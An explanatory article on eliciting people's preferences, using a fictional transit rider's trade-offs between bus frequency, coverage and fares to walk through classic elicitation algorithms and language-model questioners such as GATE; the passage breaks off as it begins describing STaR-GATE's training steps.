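# Eliciting Preferences with Language Models: Questions, Hypothetical Scenarios and Stakeholder Priorities

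## What preference elicitation is and what language models add

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Economists use it to value things that have no market price, decision analysts use it to help a manager or public body choose between plans, and builders of recommendation systems use it to learn what a new user likes. In each case, someone deciding on behalf of other people needs to know how those people rank the options and which trade-offs they would accept. In the past few years, researchers have begun using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to ask the questions.

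Having people write down what they want is the obvious method, but it can miss much of what matters to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything that had mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had already made. The students then read a prepared list of 28 objectives and ticked the ones that were relevant to them. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had listed only 6.0 of them unprompted. About 71% had overlooked at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and one in ten had overlooked the one they ranked first.

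Ticking a box takes little effort, so the students may have ticked too many objectives. A later experiment by the same researchers suggests otherwise. It involved 28 students who were choosing a summer internship at the time and had a week to think before handing in their lists. They too missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the overlooked objectives 6.8 on average, the ones they had thought of themselves 7.4, and a decoy the researchers had added 2.9, so they did not rate everything highly. Reading a plausible objective may still have made some students start to care about it, a concern that applies to every method that helps people by prompting them.

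Recognising what matters is easier than recalling it, and even a person who recalls the right things may describe them too vaguely. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a reader who says they enjoy tennis articles, which could mean news of the professional circuit or advice on improving their own serve. Showing the reader a specific article and asking whether they would open it clarifies what they mean faster than a better definition of "tennis articles" would.

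### A town with eighteen buses

Vague wishes can harm public transport. Human Transit's *Basics*, an introduction to network planning on the transit consultant Jarrett Walker's blog, describes a fictional town with 18 buses. If the planner puts all of them on the busiest roads, buses come often there, but some neighbourhoods have no service. If the planner spreads them over every street, everyone lives near a stop, but the waits are too long for almost everyone. Both networks cost the same to run. Walker writes that "There is no technical answer" to how to balance the two, and that it depends on the values of the people who live there.

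Real agencies face the same choice under tighter constraints. In the Strong Towns podcast episode *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*, Walker discussed Des Moines, Iowa, where his firm had to plan for a 10% cut in service. About ten cities pay into that system, and a network built only to attract riders would have served two of them. It is easy to sympathise with the case for wide coverage, because people in outlying areas pay taxes too and some can no longer drive. Walker explains the case for frequency to motorists by asking them to picture a gate across their driveway that opens once an hour. A third aim, affordability, conflicts with both coverage and frequency, because an agency that gives up fare income has less to spend on buses.

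Suppose a town's transit agency wants to know how its riders would weigh frequent buses, wide coverage and low fares. One rider, Ana, takes a bus from her street in the southeast and changes to a main-road bus to get to work. Her street would lose its route if the agency moved every bus to the main roads. If the agency asked what she wants from the service, she might say "a bus I can rely on". A planner could do little with that answer, because it could mean a shorter wait on the main road or a promise to keep her own route.

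### The vocabulary and the loop

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another. For example, Ana prefers the plan that keeps her local route to the plan that doubles service on the main road. A *priority weight* is a number for how much one consideration, such as coverage, matters relative to others in her choices. Ana is a *stakeholder*, someone who is affected by a decision or responsible for it, and whose priorities are meant to inform it. The councillor who votes on the budget and the neighbour who has never taken a bus are also stakeholders.

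The agency can learn Ana's preferences by showing her a *scenario*, a description of a hypothetical case, and asking her to judge it or choose between it and another. A *pairwise comparison* is a question about which of two options she prefers. The *questioner* is the system that chooses the next question. It can be a language model, an algorithm or both. The *transcript* is the record of questions and answers, and the *predictor* is the model that uses it to estimate how Ana would answer in new cases.

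These parts work in a loop:

1. The questioner asks. It might offer Ana a bus every 15 minutes on the main road, without her local route, or a bus every 30 minutes with it.
2. Ana answers, and the answer goes into the transcript.
3. The system updates its picture of her priorities.
4. The questioner uses that picture to ask again, and the cycle repeats until time or patience runs out.
5. The predictor guesses her answers to cases that the interview never touched.

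Systems differ most at the third step. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used a language model as the predictor and gave it the whole transcript as text, so updating only meant adding to the transcript. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) instead kept an explicit estimate of each person's weights in a separate statistical model and revised it after every answer.

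The fifth step lets researchers check the result. Li and colleagues gave each participant five minutes with a questioner, then had the participant and the predictor judge the same *held-out cases*, which the researchers had kept out of the interview. They measured how closely the predictor's judgments matched the participant's. They also weighed accuracy against the effort required of the person. A thousand comparisons would probably determine Ana's weights very accurately, but she would stop long before finishing them.

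### From weights to choices

To get from weights to predictions, many systems assume a *linear utility*. It scores an option by adding up the option's features, each multiplied by a priority weight:

score = (weight for frequency × frequency) + (weight for coverage × coverage) + (weight for low fares × low fares)

Let frequency be 1 if main-road buses come every 15 minutes and 0 if they come every 30. Let coverage be 1 if every neighbourhood keeps a route and 0 if the outer ones lose theirs. Let low fares be 1 if a ride costs one dollar and 0 if it costs two.

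People do not always pick the option with the higher score, least of all when the scores are close. The Bradley-Terry rule, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, allows for this by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The function on the right is the logistic function, where e is about 2.718. The chance is one half when the scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises above the other and 0 as it falls below.

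Suppose Ana's weights are 1 for frequency and 2 for coverage. Plan A offers frequent buses but not full coverage, and plan B offers the reverse. The fare is the same in both, so it cancels out. Plan A scores 1 and plan B scores 2, a difference of −1, so Ana picks plan A with probability 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 27% of the time, and plan B about 73% of the time. If the agency adds the one-dollar fare to plan A alone, and Ana's weight for low fares is 1, the scores are equal and she picks each plan half the time.

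The ratio of the weights expresses the trade-off, and their overall size expresses how consistently Ana acts on it. With weights of 2 and 4, she would still count coverage twice as heavily as frequency, but her chance of picking the frequency plan would drop to about 12%. Analysts who want only the trade-off can work from the ratio, as *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does for hospital emergency departments, with a language model in the respondent's place. That study also adds a term for the order in which the two options appear, because earlier research had found that order affects how language models judge pairs.

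In elicitation, the agency works backwards from Ana's choices to find the weights that would make them likely. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses a stricter method that treats every choice as a hard constraint. If Ana picks plan B over plan A, her weight for coverage must exceed her weight for frequency, and the method discards all weights that break this rule. The study applied it to 80 people's comparisons of language-model answers, using at most four comparisons per person. For 78 people, some set of weights fitted all their choices. For the other two, no weights did, and the method flagged the conflict. The Bradley-Terry rule would have attributed these contradictions to chance and produced weights anyway, which is convenient but can hide the fact that a person does not choose by fixed weights at all.

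Adding up features is also a simplification. Ana may value a stop near her home only if a bus comes at least once an hour, which separate weights for frequency and coverage cannot represent. Equal improvements may not be equally valuable either. Walker says the benefits of frequency grow disproportionately once buses come every 15 minutes. An analyst can add features to capture such effects, but must then estimate more weights from the same few answers.

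### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and priorities

Ana's answers to scenarios are *stated preferences*. Economists contrast them with *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, base this distinction on whether researchers observe choices in actual markets or in a survey.

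A transit agency's ticketing records contain plenty of revealed preferences, backed by the real money and time that riders spent. But the records cover only the existing network, so they omit routes that nobody has run yet and the people who, as Walker describes them, looked up a trip, found that it would take too long and never boarded. Hypothetical scenarios fill that gap. An academic review for Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, notes that such scenarios let researchers value a range of possible future changes, but are also a limitation because the choices are hypothetical. For example, Ana can choose the coverage plan in an interview without having to wait for an hourly bus.

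A single choice also doesn't show which priority led to it. If Ana picks a plan that has wider coverage, cheaper tickets and later evening buses, any of the three could be the reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that small classes had something to do with it, not that the student likes names early in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause. Finding out which feature Ana was responding to takes several comparisons that vary the features separately.

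A stated priority has the opposite defect, because it is general but leaves out the amounts. "Coverage matters more than fares" does not specify how much coverage or what fare. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. Stating one requires quantities. Ana might accept a ten-cent fare increase to keep every neighbourhood served but refuse a two-dollar one. Her weights should therefore depend on the range at stake, but in two experiments described in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights people gave when asked directly how important something was did not change with the range.

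This is a good reason to ask about concrete plans. Cleveland's transit agency did so when it surveyed the public on alternative networks. According to Human Transit, one alternative would have reduced the agency's only 15-minute bus service to every 20 minutes and brought about 25,000 more people within half a mile of a stop. A resident can weigh that trade-off, but one answer about a single pair of amounts does not show how much frequency they would give up for a given gain in coverage.

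### What a language model changes

Most of the above is older than language models. The older methods were limited because their designers had to settle the list of considerations, the wording and the answer options before the first rider took part. If the designers had not thought of evening service, Ana could not tell them about it.

A language model makes this less rigid in several ways. It can put a formal question into ordinary language. In Handa and colleagues' system, an algorithm picks two options to compare, each represented as a string of ones and zeros that mark features as present or absent. GPT-4 then turns the strings into a readable question with an example of each option. A language model can also take free-form answers. Ana might say that she does not mind a long wait during the day but will not wait at that stop after ten at night, which a tick-box would not have captured.

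A language model can also propose considerations that nobody listed. Handa and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a general description of the subject, news recommendation, and had it name ten relevant features. For a bus network, it might name reliability or the walk to the stop. Such suggestions could help fill the gaps that Bond and colleagues found in people's own lists, and participants in Li and colleagues' experiments reported that the exchange had raised points they had not anticipated. A language model can also write new scenarios on demand, whereas older systems mostly drew on a fixed pool of examples. In Li and colleagues' version, which they call generative active task elicitation, the model asks its own questions and writes its own cases.

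The same abilities give a model more influence over the answers than a printed form has, because the model suggests considerations, chooses the words and invents the cases. Psychologists had reason to worry about this kind of influence long before chatbots. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of research and concludes that people often construct their preferences while they answer, so two equivalent ways of asking can produce different rankings. If that is true of Ana, her transcript partly reflects how the interview was conducted.

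Before the agency redraws a route based on Ana's answers, it needs to know whether they are stable and faithful. Her answers are stable if she would give them again when asked the same questions, and faithful if they reflect what she cares about rather than how the questioner asked.

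## How questions were chosen before language models

Decision analysts and market researchers were questioning people like Ana decades before chatbots existed. Their methods differ in the questions, in what is updated after each answer and in when the questioning stops.

### Asking for an exact trade-off

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the classic approach in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a standard work on multi-attribute utility theory. The analyst asks the person to adjust one option until it is as good as another. Suppose Ana is again choosing between plan A, with frequent buses, and plan B, with wide coverage, but plan B now keeps only some of the outer routes. The analyst asks Ana how many outer neighbourhoods plan B would have to keep serving for her to find the two plans equally good. If she answers "half of them", her weight for frequency is half her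 weight for coverage.

Each answer of this kind gives the analyst one equation. With three considerations, two equations determine the ratios between the weights, so the analyst can stop after two questions, or perhaps ask a few more to check that the answers agree. The interview is short, but every question is hard, because few riders have worked out what share of neighbourhoods would make up for a longer wait.

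Analysts use a related question, the standard gamble, when they need the value of a whole outcome. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a typical medical version. The interviewer asks whether a patient would take a hypothetical pill that cures their condition with probability p and otherwise kills them painlessly, then varies p until the answer changes. If a cure counts as 1 and death as 0, the value of living with the condition is the p at which the answer changes. People answer least reliably near that p, where every series of questions ends. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the result also depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. The interviewer has to repeat the series for every outcome.

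### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers asked easier questions, and more of them. In conjoint analysis, a respondent looks at several complete products and picks one, as a shopper would. Researchers then use a statistical model to find the feature weights that best explain the choices. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2003) describes a study that helped a university redesign its executive education, in which 354 people answered online questions that each offered four programmes varying on eight features.

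A conventional conjoint survey fixes its questions in advance. The analyst estimates the weights afterwards, often using other respondents' answers to fill in what one person's few choices leave uncertain. Because the questions don't depend on earlier answers, some are wasted. If Ana has already given up frequent buses to save a third of the outer routes, the analyst learns little by asking whether she would do the same to save all of them.

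### Cutting down the range of possible weights

An adaptive survey avoids that waste by choosing each question based on the answers so far. The polyhedral method in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, by Toubia, Simester and colleagues, keeps track of all the combinations of weights that fit a respondent's answers and picks the question that should narrow them down fastest. It estimates the respondent's weights as a point near the middle of the remaining possibilities. Engineers call the general technique a cutting-plane method because each answer cuts away part of the space of possible weights.

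Without fares, the example has two features, coverage and frequency. Ana's weights of 2 and 1 for these become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1. If w is her weight for coverage, her weight for frequency is 1 − w. The questioner doesn't know w and starts with a range from 0 to 1. Plan A, with frequent buses and no outer routes, scores 1 − w. Plan B, with half-hourly buses and a share c of the outer routes, scores c × w. The plans tie when w = 1/(1 + c), so the questioner can choose c to put the tie in the middle of the current range.

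| Question | Outer neighbourhoods that plan B keeps | Ana picks | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | B | 0.500 to 1.000 |
| 2 | 33% | A | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 3 | 60% | B | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 4 | 45% | A | 0.625 to 0.688 |
| 5 | 52% | B | 0.656 to 0.688 |

Each answer halves the range, so after five answers it is 1/32 wide and still contains Ana's true weight of 0.667. The questioner stops once the range is narrow enough for the purpose.

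With three features, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the part of it on one side of a line. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method in six dimensions. It builds two options that score equally under the current central estimate of the weights and differ along the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.

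### What one wrong answer does

Suppose Ana misreads the first question and picks plan A. The questioner discards every weight above 0.5, including her true one. The next plans must tie at a weight below 0.5, so it offers smaller improvements in frequency against full coverage. Ana answers the next four questions correctly and picks coverage each time. The range narrows to 0.47 to 0.50, and the result looks precise because the width is 1/32, the same as before. No later answer can restore the weights that the first one removed.

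Zilberstein and colleagues correct for this with a noise margin, δ. When Ana picks plan A over plan B, the questioner concludes only that A's score is no more than δ below B's. Her mistaken first answer then means that 1 − w is at least w − δ, so w is at most (1 + δ)/2. With a margin of 0.4, weights up to 0.70 remain possible, including hers. With a margin of 0.1, the limit is 0.55, which still excludes her true weight. The margin must be at least a third of a point, because that is how much better plan B really was for her.

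A margin therefore works best for near-ties, where people make mistakes most often, and less well for misread questions. It also makes correct answers narrow the range less. Even if Ana made no mistakes, a margin of 0.1 would leave a range of about 0.60 to 0.73, however many comparisons of these two features she answered. With a margin of 0.4, the range would never get narrower than about 0.40 to 0.93.

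Marketing researchers met the same problem in the polyhedral method. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) acknowledged that the method let response errors carry forward, and made it probabilistic. An answer then makes some weights less likely without ruling them out, so later answers can make those weights likely again. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues also accounted for response errors when choosing questions, and their questionnaires outperformed existing ones in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people. However, *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* points out that a full Bayesian update often requires integrating over many dimensions, which takes so much computing time that a proper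 search for the best next question is impractical.

### Asking only what the decision needs

Narrowing the range for Ana's weight is useful only if it could change what the agency does. Chajewska and colleagues chose questions on this basis. Their method starts with a probability distribution, learned from other people, over what a person might value. It then scores each possible question by its *value of information*, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision.

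Say the town can choose only between plan A and a version of plan B that keeps every outer route, and the agency considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. Either plan then has an expected score of 0.5. If the agency asks whether w is above 0.5, it can pick the better plan either way, and the expected score rises to 0.75. That question has a value of 0.25. Asking whether w is above 0.9 has a value of only 0.09, since the answer will usually be no and will leave the agency only a little wiser. A question about heated shelters, which neither plan includes, has no value at all. (Expected information gain, by contrast, would reward any question that reduced uncertainty about Ana.)

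The agency can stop after the first of these questions because no further answer could change which plan suits her, even though it has narrowed her weight only to half the original range.

Chajewska and colleagues tried this on prenatal testing. Two tests can detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but each carries a risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends heavily on how a woman regards miscarriage and having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors had instead recommended testing to all women over 35. The researchers used the recorded values of 51 pregnant women, four-fifths of them to set the starting probabilities and the rest as test cases. The computer asked standard-gamble questions, updated the probabilities after each answer, and stopped once the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a set threshold. Although the model had 108 possible outcomes, the computer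 needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average under the looser of two thresholds, depending on the woman's age. Under the stricter one it needed 5.9 to 9.0.

Its questions also tended to fall well away from the point where a person would be indifferent between the options, which should make them easier to answer than the near-ties of a cutting-plane method. But the answers in this test came from recorded values, so the test couldn't show the effects of people getting tired or changing their minds. The method also looks only one question ahead, because weighing every possible sequence of questions would take too much computation. On when to stop asking, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* adds that an answer can be useful but not useful enough to justify the effort of getting it.

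### Guarding against the worst case

The agency may have no data to estimate how likely each weight is. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that needs only the range of weights still possible. The *maximum regret* of a plan is the most a person could lose by getting that plan instead of their favourite, across all the weights that fit their answers. The computer recommends the plan with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called *minimax regret*.

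A compromise, plan C, would deliver 60% of the frequency gain and 60% of the coverage gain, so it would score 0.6 whatever Ana's weights are. Before she answers anything, plans A and B each have a maximum regret of 1, because she might care only about the feature that the plan lacks. Plan C's maximum regret is 0.4, so it is the cautious choice. After Ana picks B in the first comparison of the table above, w is at least 0.5 and B's maximum regret falls to 0.1. After her third answer, B scores at least 0.625 and no other plan can beat it, so its regret is zero and the questioning can stop.

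Boutilier and colleagues considered comparison questions and questions about whether a particular value lies above or below some number. Their experiments used the second kind. One strategy always halved the widest remaining range, which gave the best theoretical guarantee. Another, which concentrated on the values that mattered to the current recommendation, worked much better in practice.

Boutilier and colleagues argue that a recommendation that is good on average is little comfort to someone for whom it turns out badly. They report that procurement clients objected to automated systems that could not limit how much they might overspend. Critics answer that minimax regret is too cautious, and that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others it recommends. Boutilier and colleagues accept that these are problems for a theory of how people should choose, but their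 concern is a computer's ignorance of what the user wants, which a few questions can reduce.

Zilberstein and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty, which is that a guarantee about regret covers only the plans being considered at the time. If the agency thinks of another plan next year, Ana's three answers may no longer be enough, whereas a close estimate of her weights would still apply. A town with one decision to make can ask its riders many fewer questions by using value of information or minimax regret, but a town that redraws its network every few years has more reason to learn the weights.

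### Learning preferences without fixed weights

Preferential Bayesian optimisation also uses pairwise comparisons, but it does not assume that an option's score is the sum of separate scores for its features. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) applies it to rented housing. The method uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible scoring functions in which similar options usually get similar scores. When a person prefers one flat to another, the estimated scores rise for the chosen flat and flats like it, fall for the rejected flat and flats like it, and become less uncertain for both groups.

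Eichelbeck and colleagues' system next presents the pair of flats whose better member has the highest expected score. This favours flats that are probably good and flats the model is still unsure about. Questioning stops when the remaining uncertainty is acceptable or the system reaches its question limit.

Such a model could learn that Ana values her local route only if a bus comes at least once an hour. But it has to learn this from answers about similar plans, and the number of plans to explore grows exponentially with the number of features. Eichelbeck and colleagues therefore compress the features into a smaller set before asking any questions. In tests with simulated users, this improved the accuracy of the final rankings by 12%.

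### How many questions are necessary

Mathematical results show limits to what well-chosen questions can achieve. Zilberstein and colleagues first assume only that preferences are *monotone*, meaning that more of a good thing never makes an option worse. Under this assumption, any method that reliably finds the best option for two people combined needs information that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

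The proof considers options that put everything into half of the objectives. Six objectives give 20 such options and twenty objectives give 184,756. A person with monotone preferences could like any collection of these and dislike the rest, so an answer about one option gives no information about the others. Finding an option that two people both like is then as hard as finding a common entry in two long private lists. Computer scientists have proved that this requires communication proportional to the length of the lists. A comparison with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) carries less than two bits, so the number of questions must grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

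Linear utilities require far fewer comparisons. With d objectives and a permitted error of ε, any method that must always succeed needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons. This is because the number of weight vectors it must tell apart grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d − 1), and each answer can divide the candidates into at most three groups. Halving the permitted error therefore adds a fixed number of questions to this minimum, and doubling the number of objectives roughly doubles it.

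Zilberstein and colleagues also compared several algorithms on simulated people with six weights. Random questions did not reach the target accuracy within 250 comparisons, while a cutting-plane method needed up to about 50. Their own algorithm starts with cutting planes, then switches to a slower procedure with a proven limit on its length. It needed fewer comparisons than the cutting-plane method, and about 40 on average with real participants. A rival algorithm, whose proven limit is close to the theoretical minimum, needed about as many comparisons as theirs but was the most affected by errors in the simulated answers. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing an algorithm for real people.

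### What the linear form buys and what it risks

The linear form makes a short interview possible because each choice Ana makes between two networks also reveals something about how she would rate thousands of others she has never seen. The interview produces a few numbers that a councillor can read and dispute.

The same extrapolation can also produce wrong predictions. Suppose every plan in Ana's interview ran at least one bus an hour on the outer routes, and linear weights might fit all her answers. The agency then considers a cheaper network that reaches every neighbourhood once every three hours. The model predicts that she would welcome it, but she would have no use for such an infrequent bus. Asking her about more plans with at least hourly service would only make the agency more confident in the wrong prediction.

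Boutilier and colleagues take a middle way. Their model adds up the values of small groups of features, so frequency and coverage could form one group and fares another. Features within a group can interact in any way. In a prenatal testing example from Chajewska and colleagues, such a split cuts the number of values to find from more than 70 to 27. An analyst still has to know which features belong together.

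### Interviews in software engineering

Software engineers have a different tradition, called *requirements elicitation*, for finding out what a program has to do before anyone builds it. An analyst interviews the people who will use or pay for the program, watches them work, and may show them a rough prototype to see what they object to. The questions are mostly open. The analyst updates a written list of requirements, often sorted into those the program must meet and those that would be nice to have. The work ends when new conversations stop adding to the list and the client approves it, or when the budget runs out.

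An analyst of this kind might ask Ana to describe her last trip to work. She might mention that her local bus often arrives two minutes after the main-road bus has left, so she needs a timed connection. None of the algorithms above could have identified that need from her choices between frequency, coverage and fares. But a skilled person has to interview each rider, and the interview would not show how many cents more Ana would pay for a timed connection.

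### Features and wording

All the algorithms need a list of features in advance, such as the six objectives that the heart-transplant researchers drew up with clinical experts. If a list for the bus network left out timed connections, the cutting-plane method would still produce a narrow range for Ana's weight on coverage. It would count any choice she made because of a timed connection as evidence about coverage or frequency.

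Someone also has to turn the numbers into a question that a person can answer. The fourth comparison in Ana's table includes a plan that keeps 45% of the outer routes. That percentage is enough for the algorithm, but Ana would first want to know whether the plan keeps the route on her own street.

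## Language models as questioners

A language model could ask Ana which street she lives on and then ask about the route that serves it. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), Li and colleagues have a general-purpose chat model ask such questions. They posted a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Two axes and an objective

Li and colleagues sort elicitation methods along two axes. A method is passive if the person supplies everything in one go, and interactive if later questions can depend on earlier answers. It is example-based if the person can only label cases, and free-form if they can write what they like. For Ana, the four combinations would look like this:

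| | Examples | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | She labels a fixed set of bus plans as good or bad | She writes a paragraph about what she wants |
| Interactive | A computer picks each new plan from a pool, based on her earlier labels | A language model asks her questions, based on her earlier answers |

GATE is in the bottom-right cell. The top-right cell is ordinary prompting, in which people write instructions for a chatbot, and the bottom-left cell is what machine-learning researchers call active learning.

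Li and colleagues express the balance between accuracy and effort as a quantity to keep as small as possible, on average across people:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is everything the person has told the system, such as a transcript, and C(s) is the effort it took, for example the number of words they typed. The person's judgments are f, the predictor's are f̂(s), and A is the average gap between them. The constants α and β set how much effort a gain in accuracy justifies. Suppose the agency measures effort in minutes and the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, with α at 0.01 and β at 1. Five more minutes of Ana's time then add 0.05 to the total, so they are worthwhile only if they narrow the gap by more than 0.05.

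Li and colleagues did not optimise this quantity directly, but compared methods at the same five-minute limit.

### Three kinds of question

Before each question, GATE gives GPT-4 a description of the subject and the transcript so far, and instructs it to write the most informative next question. The prompt also includes instructions to cover new ground, ask for only a little at a time and avoid jargon. GATE doesn't calculate how informative a question would be, but leaves the choice to GPT-4.

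In one version, the model generates an example for the person to judge. The preprint excerpts an interview about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 described someone stealing from a large corporation, which would hardly notice the loss, to feed their family. The participant did not object to this, but would have if the motive had been revenge on the corporation. The participant could bring up revenge, which GPT-4 had not mentioned, because the answer was free-form rather than yes or no.

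In another version, the model asks yes-or-no questions, which can be more general than a single case and are still easy to answer. When GPT-4 asked one participant whether they enjoyed articles about politics and current events, they replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles.

When using open questions, GPT-4 asked one participant which online communities they took part in and what drew them there. The participant named Reddit, because they could fine-tune what they saw and disliked generic feeds. GPT-4 then asked which Reddit forums they visited. Answers to open questions can contain a lot of information, but they take more effort to write, and the predictor has to infer a participant's taste in newspaper articles from the forums they like.

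For the bus network, a generated example might be a plan that doubles service on the main road and ends Ana's local route at 8 p.m. A yes-or-no question might be whether she ever travels after 10 p.m. An open question about what usually goes wrong on her trips could lead her to mention the missed connection between her two buses.

Li and colleagues also tried letting people converse freely with the model. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest answer and lost track of the task. Restricting it to one type of question reduced these problems but did not end them. When they used Mixtral, an open model, as the questioner, one participant who mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction got more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read articles about how running builds resilience in a post-apocalyptic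 scenario.

### How Li and colleagues tested it

The experiment involved 388 people, most of them from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person used one method on one subject, so each group had 19 to 31 people. The subjects were which online articles someone would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and what a valid email address looks like. Besides the three versions of GATE, Li and colleagues tested written instructions, where participants had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in a paragraph. For articles, they also tested labelling, with examples chosen either at random or for variety.

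Afterwards, participants judged a held-out set of 16 newspaper and magazine articles, 28 situations in which someone steals bread, or 54 strings of text that might be email addresses. GPT-4 read each person's transcript and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. Its score for a case was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it estimated an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 when they did and 0.2 when they did not.

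The main measure also rewarded speed. After each minute of the interview, Li and colleagues calculated how much the average score had improved over the score of a prediction made without a transcript. They plotted the improvement against time and took the area under the curve. For example, suppose two questioners each improve the score by 0.10 over five minutes. If one makes the whole gain steadily during the first minute, its area is 0.45, while the other, improving steadily over all five minutes, gets 0.25.

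People disagreed enough on the held-out cases that a predictor could not do well just by guessing the majority answer. Their answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about what a 78-to-22 split would give. An even split would give 1 bit.

### What the results support

All three versions of GATE improved on predictions made without an interview. The improvement was statistically significant for articles and bread, but for email addresses it was significant only with the generated examples. Open questions did better than every older method on articles and email addresses, and about as well as written instructions on bread.

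The win on email addresses is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants' written instructions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information, so a questioner could beat them while adding very little. The drop may have been noise, but some participants also described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The email task also measured what people believed about a technical format, whereas a transit agency wants to know how people weigh competing priorities.

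The bread task comes closest to Ana's problem, because participants had to weigh need, harm and motive. On that task, five minutes of questions from the language model did no better than a paragraph of written instructions. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that GATE is better than written instructions at capturing this kind of trade-off, though with about 30 people per method, it could have missed a modest advantage.

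GATE's lead is also smaller on other measures. When Li and colleagues compared scores only at the end of the five minutes, the lead was often no longer significant. GATE seems to have gathered useful information sooner, after which its gains levelled off. Li and colleagues also tested only whether the predictor gave higher probabilities to cases a person accepted than to those they rejected. The improvements on this test were smaller and varied more.

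The evidence on effort is more favourable. On a seven-point scale, participants generally rated the interactive methods less mentally demanding than writing instructions, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes-or-no questions. People who wrote instructions also overestimated how complete these were. For articles, they rated their coverage of what mattered at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the held-out cases and 3.9 afterwards. For bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Bond and colleagues' students had similar trouble listing their own objectives. (A comparison with people who had only written instructions showed no sign that GATE had shifted participants' judgments.)

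### What newer models change

The published version of the study includes tests with two other models. On articles, Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4, both as questioner and as predictor. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4's transcripts to its successor, GPT-4o, to see whether it would predict better. With GPT-4o, open questions still beat the older methods on articles but fell behind them on email addresses.

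Li and colleagues attribute the weaker email results to GPT-4o's greater sensitivity to mistaken answers. One participant said "no" when GPT-4 asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, then accepted an address that contained one. GPT-4 predicted that the participant would accept it, while GPT-4o predicted a rejection. The participant may have meant only that a period was not required, which would make the answer ambiguous rather than mistaken. Either way, a predictor that follows the transcript more closely needs clearer questions, and a good questioner would have asked the participant to clarify the answer.

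Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, Mixtral and GPT-4o, so these results are a weak guide to how well they would ask questions. In particular, free conversation may have failed because of the limitations of early models.

Newer models can also elicit preferences by generating whole interfaces, not just text. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people interfaces from Claude Artifacts, a commercial tool, for tasks such as planning an event. When prompted to say what they would change, the participants made 332 requests. Several explained that a polished design looked finished, so they had not thought to change it or could not picture an alternative. One said that plain boxes would have made it obvious that the design could still be changed.

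Kim and colleagues then built a system that puts questions, rough sketches and alternative versions into the interface. They tried it with 12 people, and with three more over three days. How people responded to being asked depended more on the person than on the task. These groups are very small, but the finding suggests that the agency should not use one style of question for every rider. The comments about polish are also relevant to bus maps, since Ana might correct a rough sketch of the network more readily than a finished map.

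### Training a model to ask

GATE's instructions don't change based on how useful the model's questions are, so researchers have tried training models to ask better ones. Standard chat training may work against this goal. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that linked training on human ratings with fewer follow-up questions.

Training requires a score for each question or conversation. STaR-GATE derives the score from how much a conversation helps a model give a personalised reply. It uses 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and 110 invented people, such as June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn. Each round of training has four steps:

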